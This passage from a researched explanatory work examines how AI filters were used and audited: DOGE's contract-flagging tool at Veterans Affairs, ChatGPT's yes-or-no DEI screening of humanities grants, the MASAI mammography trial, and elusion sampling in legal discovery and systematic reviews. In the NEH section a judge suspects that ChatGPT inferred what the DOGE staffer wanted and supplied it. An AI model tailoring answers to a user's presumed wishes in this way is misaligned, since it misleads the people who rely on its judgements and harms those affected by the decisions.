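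The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints from ProPublica the instructions Lavingia gave the model. They ranked contracts by their distance from patients. Bedside nursing was safe, and so were "necessary consultants" whose work employees could not take over. Anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" was munchable, as was any service employees could easily provide. The instructions did not explain how to count layers or judge what employees could do.

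ProPublica analyzed the prompts and found that these last two tests mattered most. For a third of the contracts flagged as munchable, one reason given was that employees could do the work. Lavingia acknowledged that the department could not hire people to do it because of a hiring freeze. The tool also flagged contracts for internet service, which it described as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". That is accurate, but a hospital still needs the internet, so the fault was in the definition, which the model had applied reasonably well.

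The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the department already had under contract. Cutting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) work was one of the administration's main priorities, and the instructions marked DEI contracts as munchable. Because of the cut-off, the tool flagged very few contracts on that ground. Procurement experts told ProPublica that details about DEI rarely appear in a contract's opening pages.

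The tool also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected these figures. Reviewers can catch a wrong price fairly easily because public databases contain the right one, but it is harder to notice when a sensible-looking justification ignores something on a later page of the contract.

In one case the model wrote "not found" for every detail it was supposed to extract and still labelled the contract munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients and which were described in the contract as critical safety devices. The published instructions let the model answer "N/A" for changes to existing contracts, but not for contracts it could not identify. Lavingia could have had the tool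 send the unidentified contracts to a person without a recommendation.

The tool might have flagged the lifts even if it had been given more text. Its instructions protected "maintenance of critical medical equipment" but also listed as munchable "healthcare technology management", which in hospitals usually means looking after medical equipment. A later addition to the instructions corrected only past errors in which the tool had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that the tool was not aggressive enough. Correcting only this kind of error will tend to make the list longer, whether or not it becomes more accurate.

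### Who could save a contract

Lavingia said he gave VA employees a list of contracts with the munchable ones at the top, and that nobody ended a contract without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent".

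It is less clear what happened to a contract if nobody defended it. Before Lavingia arrived, DOGE was already sending the department lists of contracts to cancel, and employees sometimes had only a few hours to respond. One internal email told them to object if a cancellation was "not acceptable", and to justify the contract in at most 255 characters. Under that procedure, a contract whose manager was on leave could end by default. The email predates the AI tool, so the same limits may not have applied to Lavingia's list. Employees also said they could not see who made the final decisions.

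Reviewers appear to have stopped or delayed many cancellations. The department said it had ended nearly 600 contracts in all. Even if all of them came from the tool's list, about 70% of the flagged contracts were still in force when ProPublica reported. ProPublica confirmed at least two dozen cancellations from the list, including maintenance of a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. But reviewers might have chosen those contracts without the tool. The department could show whether the tool affected these choices by publishing cancellation rates for similar contracts that it did and did not flag. According to ProPublica, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

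### A yes-or-no question about humanities grants

In early April 2025, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. Scholarly associations and writers sued. The most detailed account is Judge McMahon's ruling (2026), *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

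NEH employees rated grants made since January 2021 for their connection with DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology". Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. For each grant that NEH staff had rated "not applicable", Fox gave ChatGPT the description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation, in less than 120 characters.

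Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it. The words "at all" also meant that even a slight connection to DEI was enough for a yes. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, for old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, and for repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany. *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports another yes for a museum's heating and air conditioning. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and supplied it. That is plausible but untested, and such a loose question would have produced many yeses anyway.

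ChatGPT's only input was the short description of each grant in a spreadsheet. Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the applications or the agency's earlier reviews either. A panel of experts, agency staff and a national council normally review a grant before the chair approves it.

A yes from ChatGPT was enough to end a grant. Neither Fox nor the government could name a case in which Fox disagreed with a yes and kept the grant. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, had the legal authority to decide, but did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons on the list. On April 1 he asked Fox to spare the grants whose stated reason showed no DEI component, but told him "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and DOGE sent the cancellations under McDonald's name.

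McDonald later testified that he had made the final decisions, but McMahon did not accept this. McDonald had seen the list and objected to parts of it, so he mainly lacked authority. Knowing about ChatGPT would have strengthened his argument, but DOGE could still have ignored it.

### One grant, three questions

One of the cancelled grants would have paid to digitise mid-twentieth-century African-American newspapers from Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. ChatGPT linked it to DEI because it "contributes to inclusivity by preserving and sharing underrepresented voices". The law that created the NEH tells it to support work reflecting the culture of minority communities, among other things, and to give "particular regard" to underrepresented scholars and institutions. Here is how the grant might have fared under two other questions based on that law:

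| Question | Text needed | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it relate at all to DEI? (the question Fox asked) | Short description | Yes | Cancel |
| Does it serve a purpose that Congress set for the agency? | Short description and the law | Very probably yes | Keep |
| Has the recipient failed to do what the grant was for? | The recipient's reports | Impossible to tell from the description | Keep, unless the reports show a failure |

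The first two questions concern the same feature of the project, which counts against the grant in one and in its favour in the other. Giving ChatGPT the full application would not have helped, because a longer description of the newspapers would still relate to DEI in some way. The third question is closest to the agency's past practice. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with about two decades there, could recall only a couple of terminated grants, and his examples involved recipients who had broken the terms.

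### Would officials have made the cuts anyway?

At the NEH, most of the evidence suggests that they would. Before he met the agency's leaders, Fox had searched the grants for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay" and sorted some into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet of 1,295 grants from the Biden years, with $322 million that the government could "presumably" claw back. McDonald understood the aim to be "a clean slate".

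DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, a cancellation rate of roughly 97%. With so few grants spared, the filter had little influence on which ones were cancelled. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE ended solely because it had classed them as DEI, which leaves about 420 others on the lists. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that Cavanaugh testified that reducing the federal deficit was more important than the income people lost.

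But the AI made the cuts easier to carry out. The agency's employees had found no connection to DEI in the grants that Fox submitted, and ChatGPT gave him a written reason to overrule them without reading the applications. It also made a bulk cancellation look more like a set of individual decisions. Without ChatGPT, Fox could have relied on his keywords, but someone would then have had to explain why a restored Dutch house counted as DEI, or admit that DEI was not the reason for canceling the grant.

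At the VA, the tool probably had more influence over which contracts came under threat, since it flagged only about 3% of the department's total. Lavingia said nobody could review so many contracts by hand in 30 days. Without the tool, DOGE might have missed the deadline or used a cruder rule, such as cancelling the most expensive consulting contracts. It might then not have noticed the ceiling lifts and the internet service. But DOGE was cutting contracts there before the tool existed, and its staff pushed for a longer list, so the decision to cut was theirs.

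Intent is easier to establish here than it was with Gary's steel company, because the officials stated their aims. It is harder to tell how far the software's mistakes changed which projects they ended, and neither agency has published figures that would show this.

### What the court decided

The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", because DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. On May 7, 2026, she ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. ChatGPT's explanations became evidence for the plaintiffs by showing that hundreds of grants were on the list only because they concerned a particular race, sex or other protected group.

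The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned keyword searches or AI. After the court ordered a fuller search, the government handed over about 3,700 more. McMahon had temporarily blocked the cancellations in 2025 on free-speech grounds, but she did not then think the plaintiffs were likely to prove that DOGE had exceeded its authority. She changed her view after seeing the new documents and testimony.

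Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia reports that the ruling permanently bars the government from enforcing the cancellations and that the NEH has begun restoring the grants. In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a separate dispute over cuts to research grants at the University of California, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*.

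McMahon's decision does not prohibit agencies from using AI to choose which grants to end. She did not rule on the plaintiffs' claim that it was arbitrary to cancel grants in bulk without considering each one. An agency head with proper authority and a lawful aim might therefore still try to rely on a one-line question and a short description.

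## Breast-cancer screening in Sweden: AI triage with follow-up of patients

When Allegheny County dismissed a call, it often never learned whether the child was in danger. Missed breast cancers are easier to discover, because many grow until the woman or her doctor notices them. Researchers in southwest Sweden tested AI triage this way in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). They randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported or ordinary screening, then counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed later.

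### One radiologist or two

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to call the woman back for tests. Where the MASAI trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, and two radiologists settle difficult cases at a consensus meeting. The European Commission's breast-cancer initiative, ECIBC, suggests double reading over single reading. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But double reading takes a lot of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

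In MASAI's AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score and, for images scoring 8 or more, could turn on marks showing suspicious areas after first reading the image without them. Their instructions were to call back women in the top 1% for risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they called back only 39% of them.

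The software failed to score 368 examinations, which then went through ordinary double reading. That is a safer default than the one in the Veterans Affairs contract tool.

### What happened to the two groups

One radiologist might find fewer cancers than two, so the researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, from the usual 5 or so. Lång and colleagues found 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group, and the trial continued.

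Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported detection and workload for all the women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added the interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. The main results were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

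| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |

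Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Sensitivity is the medical name for what the complaints office would call recall. (In screening, "recall" usually means calling a woman back.) The AI group had 338 cancers found at screening and about 82 interval cancers, so:

sensitivity = 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

The trial mainly tested whether AI triage would increase interval cancers. Its protocol set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, which meant that AI triage would pass if the researchers could rule out a larger increase. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, a ratio of 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper bound is only just below the limit of 1.20.

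The result is therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. It is good evidence that the new method is not much worse, but it does not establish that the method reduces interval cancers. An 18% rise would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened. Lång and colleagues set the margin by weighing interval cancers against the radiologists' workload. This was a value judgement about how many extra missed cancers the saved time could justify, but they stated the margin explicitly, so anyone who disagreed could dispute it.

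### Why interval cancers are a good check

The cancers found at screening could not show whether the triage was safe. In the safety analysis, radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, or about one per 5,000 women. Among women with a score of 10, they found about one per 14. Good triage would produce this pattern, but so would radiologists looking less carefully after seeing a low score. The six cancers could be nearly all of those in the low-scoring group, or only the obvious ones.

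Interval cancers are found outside screening, for example when a woman notices a lump and a doctor orders a biopsy. The regional cancer registry records the diagnosis whatever score the AI gave her mammogram, which avoids much of the selective-labels problem.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of Transpara, the older of which was used in MASAI. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%, but for interval cancers the figures were almost the same, at 45.0% and 44.5%. A developer who tested only on cancers that radiologists had already found would have seen a clear improvement. With either version, more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader under MASAI's rule.

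Some interval cancers occur in any screening programme, so the number in the AI group means little until it is compared with the number in the ordinary group. Random assignment also means the researchers don't have to decide which cancers someone should have seen, which is often unclear. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 and nothing abnormal in the other 82. MASAI's definition would count all 119, which is harsh on the radiologists but leaves little room for argument about what a miss is.

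The method does not reveal every missed cancer. A slow-growing tumour may go unnoticed until the next screening, and a good average can hide worse results in a small group. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and breast densities. But radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can look subtle on a mammogram, in the AI group and 40 in the ordinary group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a study that did not find lower AI scores for this type. The researchers could not compare ethnic groups because Swedish clinics do not routinely record ethnicity.

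### Two changes at once

In the AI group, most women's mammograms had one reader instead of two, but readers also had AI risk scores and marks on suspicious areas. The marks may have helped single readers find cancers they would otherwise have missed. MASAI therefore supports using the triage, scores and marks together, and a clinic that adopted only the triage could not rely on the trial's results.

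Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and a high score to make them more alert. Kristina Lång, the trial's principal investigator, said in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is studying this effect by running the same software on the ordinary group's images, so that it can compare how radiologists performed on low-scoring images with and without AI. (Despite the headline, the AI group had fewer interval cancers.)

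The setting also limits how far the results apply. All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Researchers in a British study of Google's mammography AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, had to recalibrate the system's threshold after connecting it to live clinics, because the new images differed from the earlier ones. A hospital that copied MASAI's cut-off of 10 without checking it locally might send a very different share of women to two readers.

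### When AI clears images alone

A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so a low AI score did not exclude a woman from human review. It meant that one radiologist read her images instead of two.

The safety analysis shows why some hospitals would like to let the AI clear low-scoring images on its own. If it had cleared every image scoring 1 to 7, radiologists would not have read the images of about three-quarters of the women, and screening would have missed six of the 244 cancers found in the AI group. At the 50 images an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist spends about 100 hours on low-scoring images for each cancer found. Some of that time might save more lives if spent on other work.

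But the radiologists could also call a woman back because she had reported a lump, even if her mammogram looked normal. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 callbacks. A programme that let software clear images would need another way to act on what women report, or it would ignore that evidence without anyone having decided to.

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, used the same version of Transpara to clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, by Allegretto, reports that the trial included 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. The AI strategy reduced readings by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it also raised the share of women called back from 4.8% to 5.5%.

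ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) explains that each examination in Córdoba went through both strategies. Radiologists therefore read even the images that the AI cleared, so the researchers could count the cancers it missed. ScreenPoint, which makes Transpara, reports that the AI missed 11 cancers and ordinary reading missed 54. In 10 of the 11 cases, only one of the two ordinary readers had spotted the cancer. These results are encouraging, although a cancer that both strategies missed would not appear in either count. In routine use, without a second strategy for comparison, a hospital would have to rely on interval cancers or check a sample of the cleared images to find what the AI missed.

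ScreenPoint also states that using Transpara this way is investigational. Transpara's US clearance and European certificate cover it as an aid for a physician reading the image, not for clearing images on its own. Other areas of medicine have gone further. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an autonomous system for diabetic eye disease. In a trial of 900 people, it met its targets for the US Food and Drug Administration without a specialist checking its results on the spot. It detected 87.2% of cases, missing about one in eight.

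Experts disagree about whether mammography is ready for the same step. In 2023 the Stockholm researcher Fredrik Strand told AuntMinnie that AI could now "assist and replace" radiologists' readings, after a study in which AI alone performed about as well as double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement. The review predates MASAI's interval-cancer results, but MASAI kept a radiologist for every woman, so its results do not undermine that conclusion. The Córdoba results are more relevant, and longer follow-up of those women would be more persuasive than more comparisons of accuracy.

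### What made the test possible

Few organisations that use AI triage could run a trial like MASAI. Laboratory tests can confirm whether a woman has cancer, and Sweden has registries that record the diagnosis wherever a doctor makes it. The researchers also defined a miss before they knew the results. Even if the complaints office randomly assigned complaints to AI or ordinary sorting, it would have no registry of people whom companies had cheated, so it would have to investigate some dismissed complaints itself.

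The trial also had to be very large because interval cancers are rare, with only about 175 among its 106,000 women. Recruiting so many women was feasible because the trial was part of normal screening, and only 172 declined to take part.

The trial also took nearly five years, from the first woman joining in April 2021 to the final results in January 2026, and by then a newer version of the software existed. Lång and colleagues planned to store the mammograms so that researchers could test later versions on the same women's images. This would show how a new version scores the old images, but not how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

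England is starting a larger study, which will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment had begun by early December.

### Does finding more cancers help?

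MASAI's measures count every cancer found at screening as a success. Some of these cancers would never have caused harm, and finding them, known as overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary treatment. The purpose of screening is to prevent deaths, but none of the three MASAI analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Chance may explain part of the remaining difference of about 65. The rest would be cancers that ordinary screening would have found in a later round, or cancers that would never have caused any problems.

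*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Small size is weak evidence, since a harmless cancer is also likely to be small. The AI group had 21 more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. It is reassuring that 12 of these were high-grade and none low-grade, but the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, with 100 cases in the AI group and 67 in the control group.

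The next screening round could help separate the two explanations. If the AI helped radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should remain to be found in that group next time. If the extra cancers were mostly harmless ones that would have stayed too small to detect, there should be little or no drop.

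## Searching lawsuits and medical literature: sampling what the software discarded

Some of the cancers that radiologists missed in Sweden were discovered when women found lumps. An overlooked email or research paper usually stays unnoticed, so somebody has to check what a filter discarded to learn how much it missed. American lawyers have argued over how to do this for more than a decade, and medical researchers now face much the same problem.

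In an American lawsuit, each side can request documents from the other, a process called discovery. The side that holds the documents, called the producing party, searches its own files and must hand over those that fit a request (the "responsive" ones), except for privileged material such as legal advice. A large company may have millions of documents, so software discards most of them and lawyers read some or all of the rest.

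The oldest filter is a keyword search. In technology-assisted review (TAR), software learns from lawyers' decisions about a sample of documents and predicts their decisions on the rest. The newest tools use a language model, which follows written instructions about which documents are responsive and may need no training examples.

A systematic review tries to find every study relevant to a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. Researchers search databases, screen the titles and abstracts against their criteria, and read the papers that pass. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) mentions one review with more than 8,500 abstracts to screen.

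### The elusion test in numbers

In an elusion test, people check a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed. Suppose software filters a company's 1,000,000 documents and forwards 100,000 to lawyers, who find that 12,000 are relevant. The lawyers then check a random sample of 3,000 from the 900,000 discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones.

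elusion rate = 15 ÷ 3,000 = 0.5%

estimated misses = 0.5% × 900,000 = 4,500

estimated recall = 12,000 ÷ (12,000 + 4,500) = 73%

*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) warns against misreading an elusion rate of 0.5% as a recall of 99.5%. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, while recall is the share of relevant documents that the search found. When relevant documents are rare, even a low elusion rate can mean that the software discarded a large fraction of them.

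Here is what three different results from the same sample would mean, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Relevant documents in the sample of 3,000 | Elusion rate | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to about 0.1% | up to about 900 | at least 93% |
| 15 | 0.5% (0.28–0.82%) | 4,500 (2,500–7,400) | 73% (62–83%) |
| 90 | 3% (2.4–3.7%) | 27,000 (22,000–33,000) | 31% (27–35%) |

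The first row uses the "rule of three". If a random sample of *n* documents contains no relevant ones, the true share is no more than about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. So even if a sample of 3,000 contains none, the software could still have missed up to about 900 relevant documents.

The interval in the second row is wide because it depends on only 15 relevant documents. Halving its width would take a sample roughly four times as large. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example in which lawyers check 1,500 discarded documents and find ten relevant ones. The estimated recall is 67%, but the interval runs from 41% to 83%, so a lawyer who reported only the estimate would hide most of the uncertainty.

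### How courts came to accept software

Lawyers had good reason to distrust their own searches before AI arrived. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the responsive documents, when they had found about 20%. People who read every document also miss relevant ones. Ahmadia and colleagues cite one study in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents, and another in which people found about 55% and a generative AI system found 96%. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells such a system, but the older findings do not depend on its product.

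In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Judge Andrew Peck became the first judge to expressly approve machine learning for searching documents in a lawsuit. Greenberg Traurig's *Federal judge approves predictive coding technology for ediscovery* describes the safeguards. The defendant's lawyers would check 500 documents in each of seven rounds, then check a sample of the documents the software had marked irrelevant. They also had to give the plaintiffs the non-privileged documents from each stage, along with the lawyers' relevance codes, so the plaintiffs could see how the lawyers were judging relevance while the software was still learning from those judgments.

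An antitrust case about broiler chickens produced a more detailed test. Judge Gilbert's *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), which the search expert Maura Grossman also signed as special master, told a producing party that used TAR to draw three random samples:

- 500 documents that the review had marked responsive
- 500 that human reviewers had marked non-responsive
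- 2,000 that the software had excluded from human review

A lawyer who knew the case then had to review all 3,000 documents in one mixed set, without knowing which sample each came from or how it had been classified. The other side would receive the results, the recall estimate and copies of any responsive, non-privileged documents that the review had missed. Gilbert considered a recall of 70 to 80% consistent with a good review but did not require it, because the importance of the missed documents also mattered. A party that relied entirely on human readers had to run a similar test, with 2,500 documents drawn from those its readers had rejected.

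Courts began to rule on language models in 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, LinkedIn planned to use 25 search strings to select 204,444 documents in an antitrust case. Relativity's language model would then make the final classification of each document as responsive or not, and people would check samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for estimates of elusion and error rates and for the number of human reviewers. On June 30, Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request because an earlier agreement required the parties to disclose only that they were using technology-assisted review (TAR). She would not order more disclosure unless the plaintiffs identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced.

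Peck, a retired judge, considers this the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role. He and a colleague at DLA Piper (2026) still regard elusion and recall as important for defending a review. But under Beeler's ruling, LinkedIn could run an elusion test without disclosing the result.

About a week later, another judge in the same district approved a very different arrangement, which both sides had agreed to, in *James v. Cerebras*, a copyright case that authors brought against an AI company. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) explains that a party using AI must disclose its prompts and check about 2,400 discarded documents, enough for a margin of error of two percentage points. The parties expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%. Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*,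 calls this limit "pretty aggressive" and says the parties must confer and take corrective measures if a review exceeds it.

The elusion limit may be much looser than it looks. In the example of a million documents, a review with 3% elusion would meet the limit while missing 27,000 of the 39,000 relevant documents. The agreement also requires the parties to report recall, which would reveal the problem, but the duty to fix it applies only if elusion exceeds the limit. A limit on recall, or on the estimated number of missed documents, would have been more useful.

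### Screening abstracts for medical reviews

*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* cites a large study in which language models reduced the human workload at the abstract stage by up to 93%. That figure means little without recall, the share of relevant papers that the models kept, because a filter that discarded everything would reduce the workload by 100%.

*AIScreenR in herpes zoster HTA* describes a 2025 test in which Vembye and colleagues used screening decisions from 22 high-quality reviews as the benchmark for a language model. The model performed about as well as human screeners, and sometimes better. This is encouraging, especially as models have improved since. But the result does not establish how a model will perform on a new review, whose criteria may be harder to apply. The benchmark also cannot identify relevant studies that the original reviewers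 missed.

Checking what the software discarded is also harder in a medical review than in a lawsuit. Suppose a team has 8,500 abstracts, of which 60 describe studies that qualify. The model forwards 595 abstracts, including 57 of the 60. This saves 93% of the reading with 95% recall, but leaves three qualifying studies among the 7,905 discarded abstracts.

If the team checks a random 300 of the discarded abstracts, it has only about an 11% chance of finding at least one of the three missed studies. If it finds none, the rule of three still allows for nearly 80 missed studies, which would mean a recall of only 42%. The team therefore could not tell from this check whether the filter was excellent or poor. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, it would need to read about 5,000 discarded abstracts, and the reading saved would fall from 93% to 34%.

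A more efficient check is to run the model on abstracts that people have already screened. If these include 60 relevant studies and the model keeps 57, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 86% to 99%. A team updating an old review may already have such a set, although that set would not test the model on new kinds of study. A team starting from nothing would have to create one, and finding 60 relevant studies by hand might mean screening most of the abstracts. Neither set should contain examples used to improve the prompt, since these would make the model look better than it is.

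*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025) sets out the joint policy of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in health care, and three other main organisations in the field. Researchers may use AI but are responsible for it. They must show that it will not compromise the rigour of their review, keep human oversight, and fully report any AI that makes or suggests judgements.

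The four bodies also support a set of recommendations on responsible AI use called RAISE. In March 2026, its organisers released new guidance on choosing and using AI tools. Cochrane explains that one category in the guidance is "requires validation within the review", which means review authors may use the AI's output if they test it on their own review and find its performance adequate, for instance comparable to people's. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* places abstract screening in this category. The company sells a screening tool, one of two that Cochrane chose from 48 submissions for a trial with its review teams. Cochrane expected results in late 2026.

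Requiring a test on each review is sensible, because performance can change with the topic and the prompt. But "comparable to human performance" could be a low standard if the human screeners are careless. Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of research integrity, suggests in her 2026 slides that researchers base the acceptable level of performance on how much harm an error could do and how closely people will oversee the tool. Missing one trial, for example, could do more harm to a review of four trials than to a review of sixty.

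### What a random sample can miss

Cameron attended a mock hearing at a legal technology conference where the judge approved a generative AI review based on its recall and precision. Writing in *Comment*, Cameron (2026) called this "precisely the problem". These figures are still much better than an assurance that the software works, but they can mislead in several ways.

Random samples are poor at finding rare, important items. In the million-document example, if one discarded email would decide the case, a sample of 3,000 has a 1 in 300 chance of including it. Gilbert's test covers whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat what the review found, but only for documents in the sample. A lawyer looking for one email would do better to search the messages of the people likely to have sent it.

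An average can also hide poor results for some types of document. The software might find nearly every relevant email but miss most of the relevant spreadsheets. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest sampling different groups of documents separately when there is reason to expect such differences. They consider one random sample enough for most cases, but that sample will contain few documents from any small group.

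The result also depends on who checks the sample. The producing party usually checks it, and may prefer not to find many missed documents. Suppose its lawyer interprets the requests so narrowly that a third of the relevant documents in the sample seem irrelevant. The lawyer would then count 10 missed documents instead of 15, and the estimated recall would rise from 73% to 80%, although the software had not improved.

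Gilbert's blind test prevents this distortion. The lawyer also judges a sample of the documents already found, without knowing which documents were discarded, and so can't judge the discarded ones more strictly. The same narrow reading would lower the estimate of relevant documents found from 12,000 to 8,000 and the estimate of those missed from 4,500 to 3,000, so recall would remain 73%.

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second look where the checker does know, so that real mistakes can be corrected. This could reintroduce bias, which is presumably why they also want a log of every changed decision.

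But the blind test does not reveal whether the lawyer defined relevance too narrowly. The other side receives copies only of missed documents that the lawyer marked responsive, so it never sees the ones the lawyer wrongly rejected. A sample tests the triage against a definition of relevance, and everyone who applies the same bad definition will make the same mistakes.

The sample is also limited to the documents that reach the software. Gilbert's rules treated the collection left after any keyword search as adequate. If a keyword search had kept only 60% of the relevant documents and the software then had a recall of 73%, the whole process would have found 44% of them (0.60 × 0.73). The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for ESI* (2023) provides for a separate test of the documents that the search terms exclude.

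### Opponents who contest the scope

Lawsuits partly correct these problems because the party that wants the missing documents has a say in the search. The requesting party writes the requests, so the producing party does not define the subject alone. Either side can ask a judge to settle disputes over what is relevant or whether a search would cost too much for what the case needs.

In the chicken case, Gilbert set a timetable for arguing about search terms. The producing party proposed terms first, and the requesting party had 12 days to suggest changes. If the producing party objected, it had eight days to justify its objection, for example by estimating how many relevant and irrelevant documents the disputed terms would add. Months later, after receiving some documents, the requesting party could propose more terms, but only once. This second round was valuable because people often learn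 a company's nicknames and code words only by reading its emails. The requesting party could also ask for the software to search all of a few people's email without any keyword filter.

Opponents can contest the definition of relevance too. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes a case in which the court let Uber see samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity, along with which items the plaintiffs had marked responsive, so that it could negotiate over the disputed ones. The court allowed this because the relevance of social media can be "a subjective question". Because Uber could also see the rejected items, it could notice if the plaintiffs had interpreted relevance narrowly, which a recall figure would not show.

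Courts do not always give opponents this much access. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), Judge Robert Illman ordered the parties to disclose their search terms but refused to let the requesting side help choose them, because he feared delays and endless disputes. According to the law firm Sidley, he also required the parties to disclose "end-to-end recall", the share of responsive documents in the collection that the whole process identified. This figure would account for documents the keyword search missed if the parties measure it against the collection as it stood before they applied the search terms.

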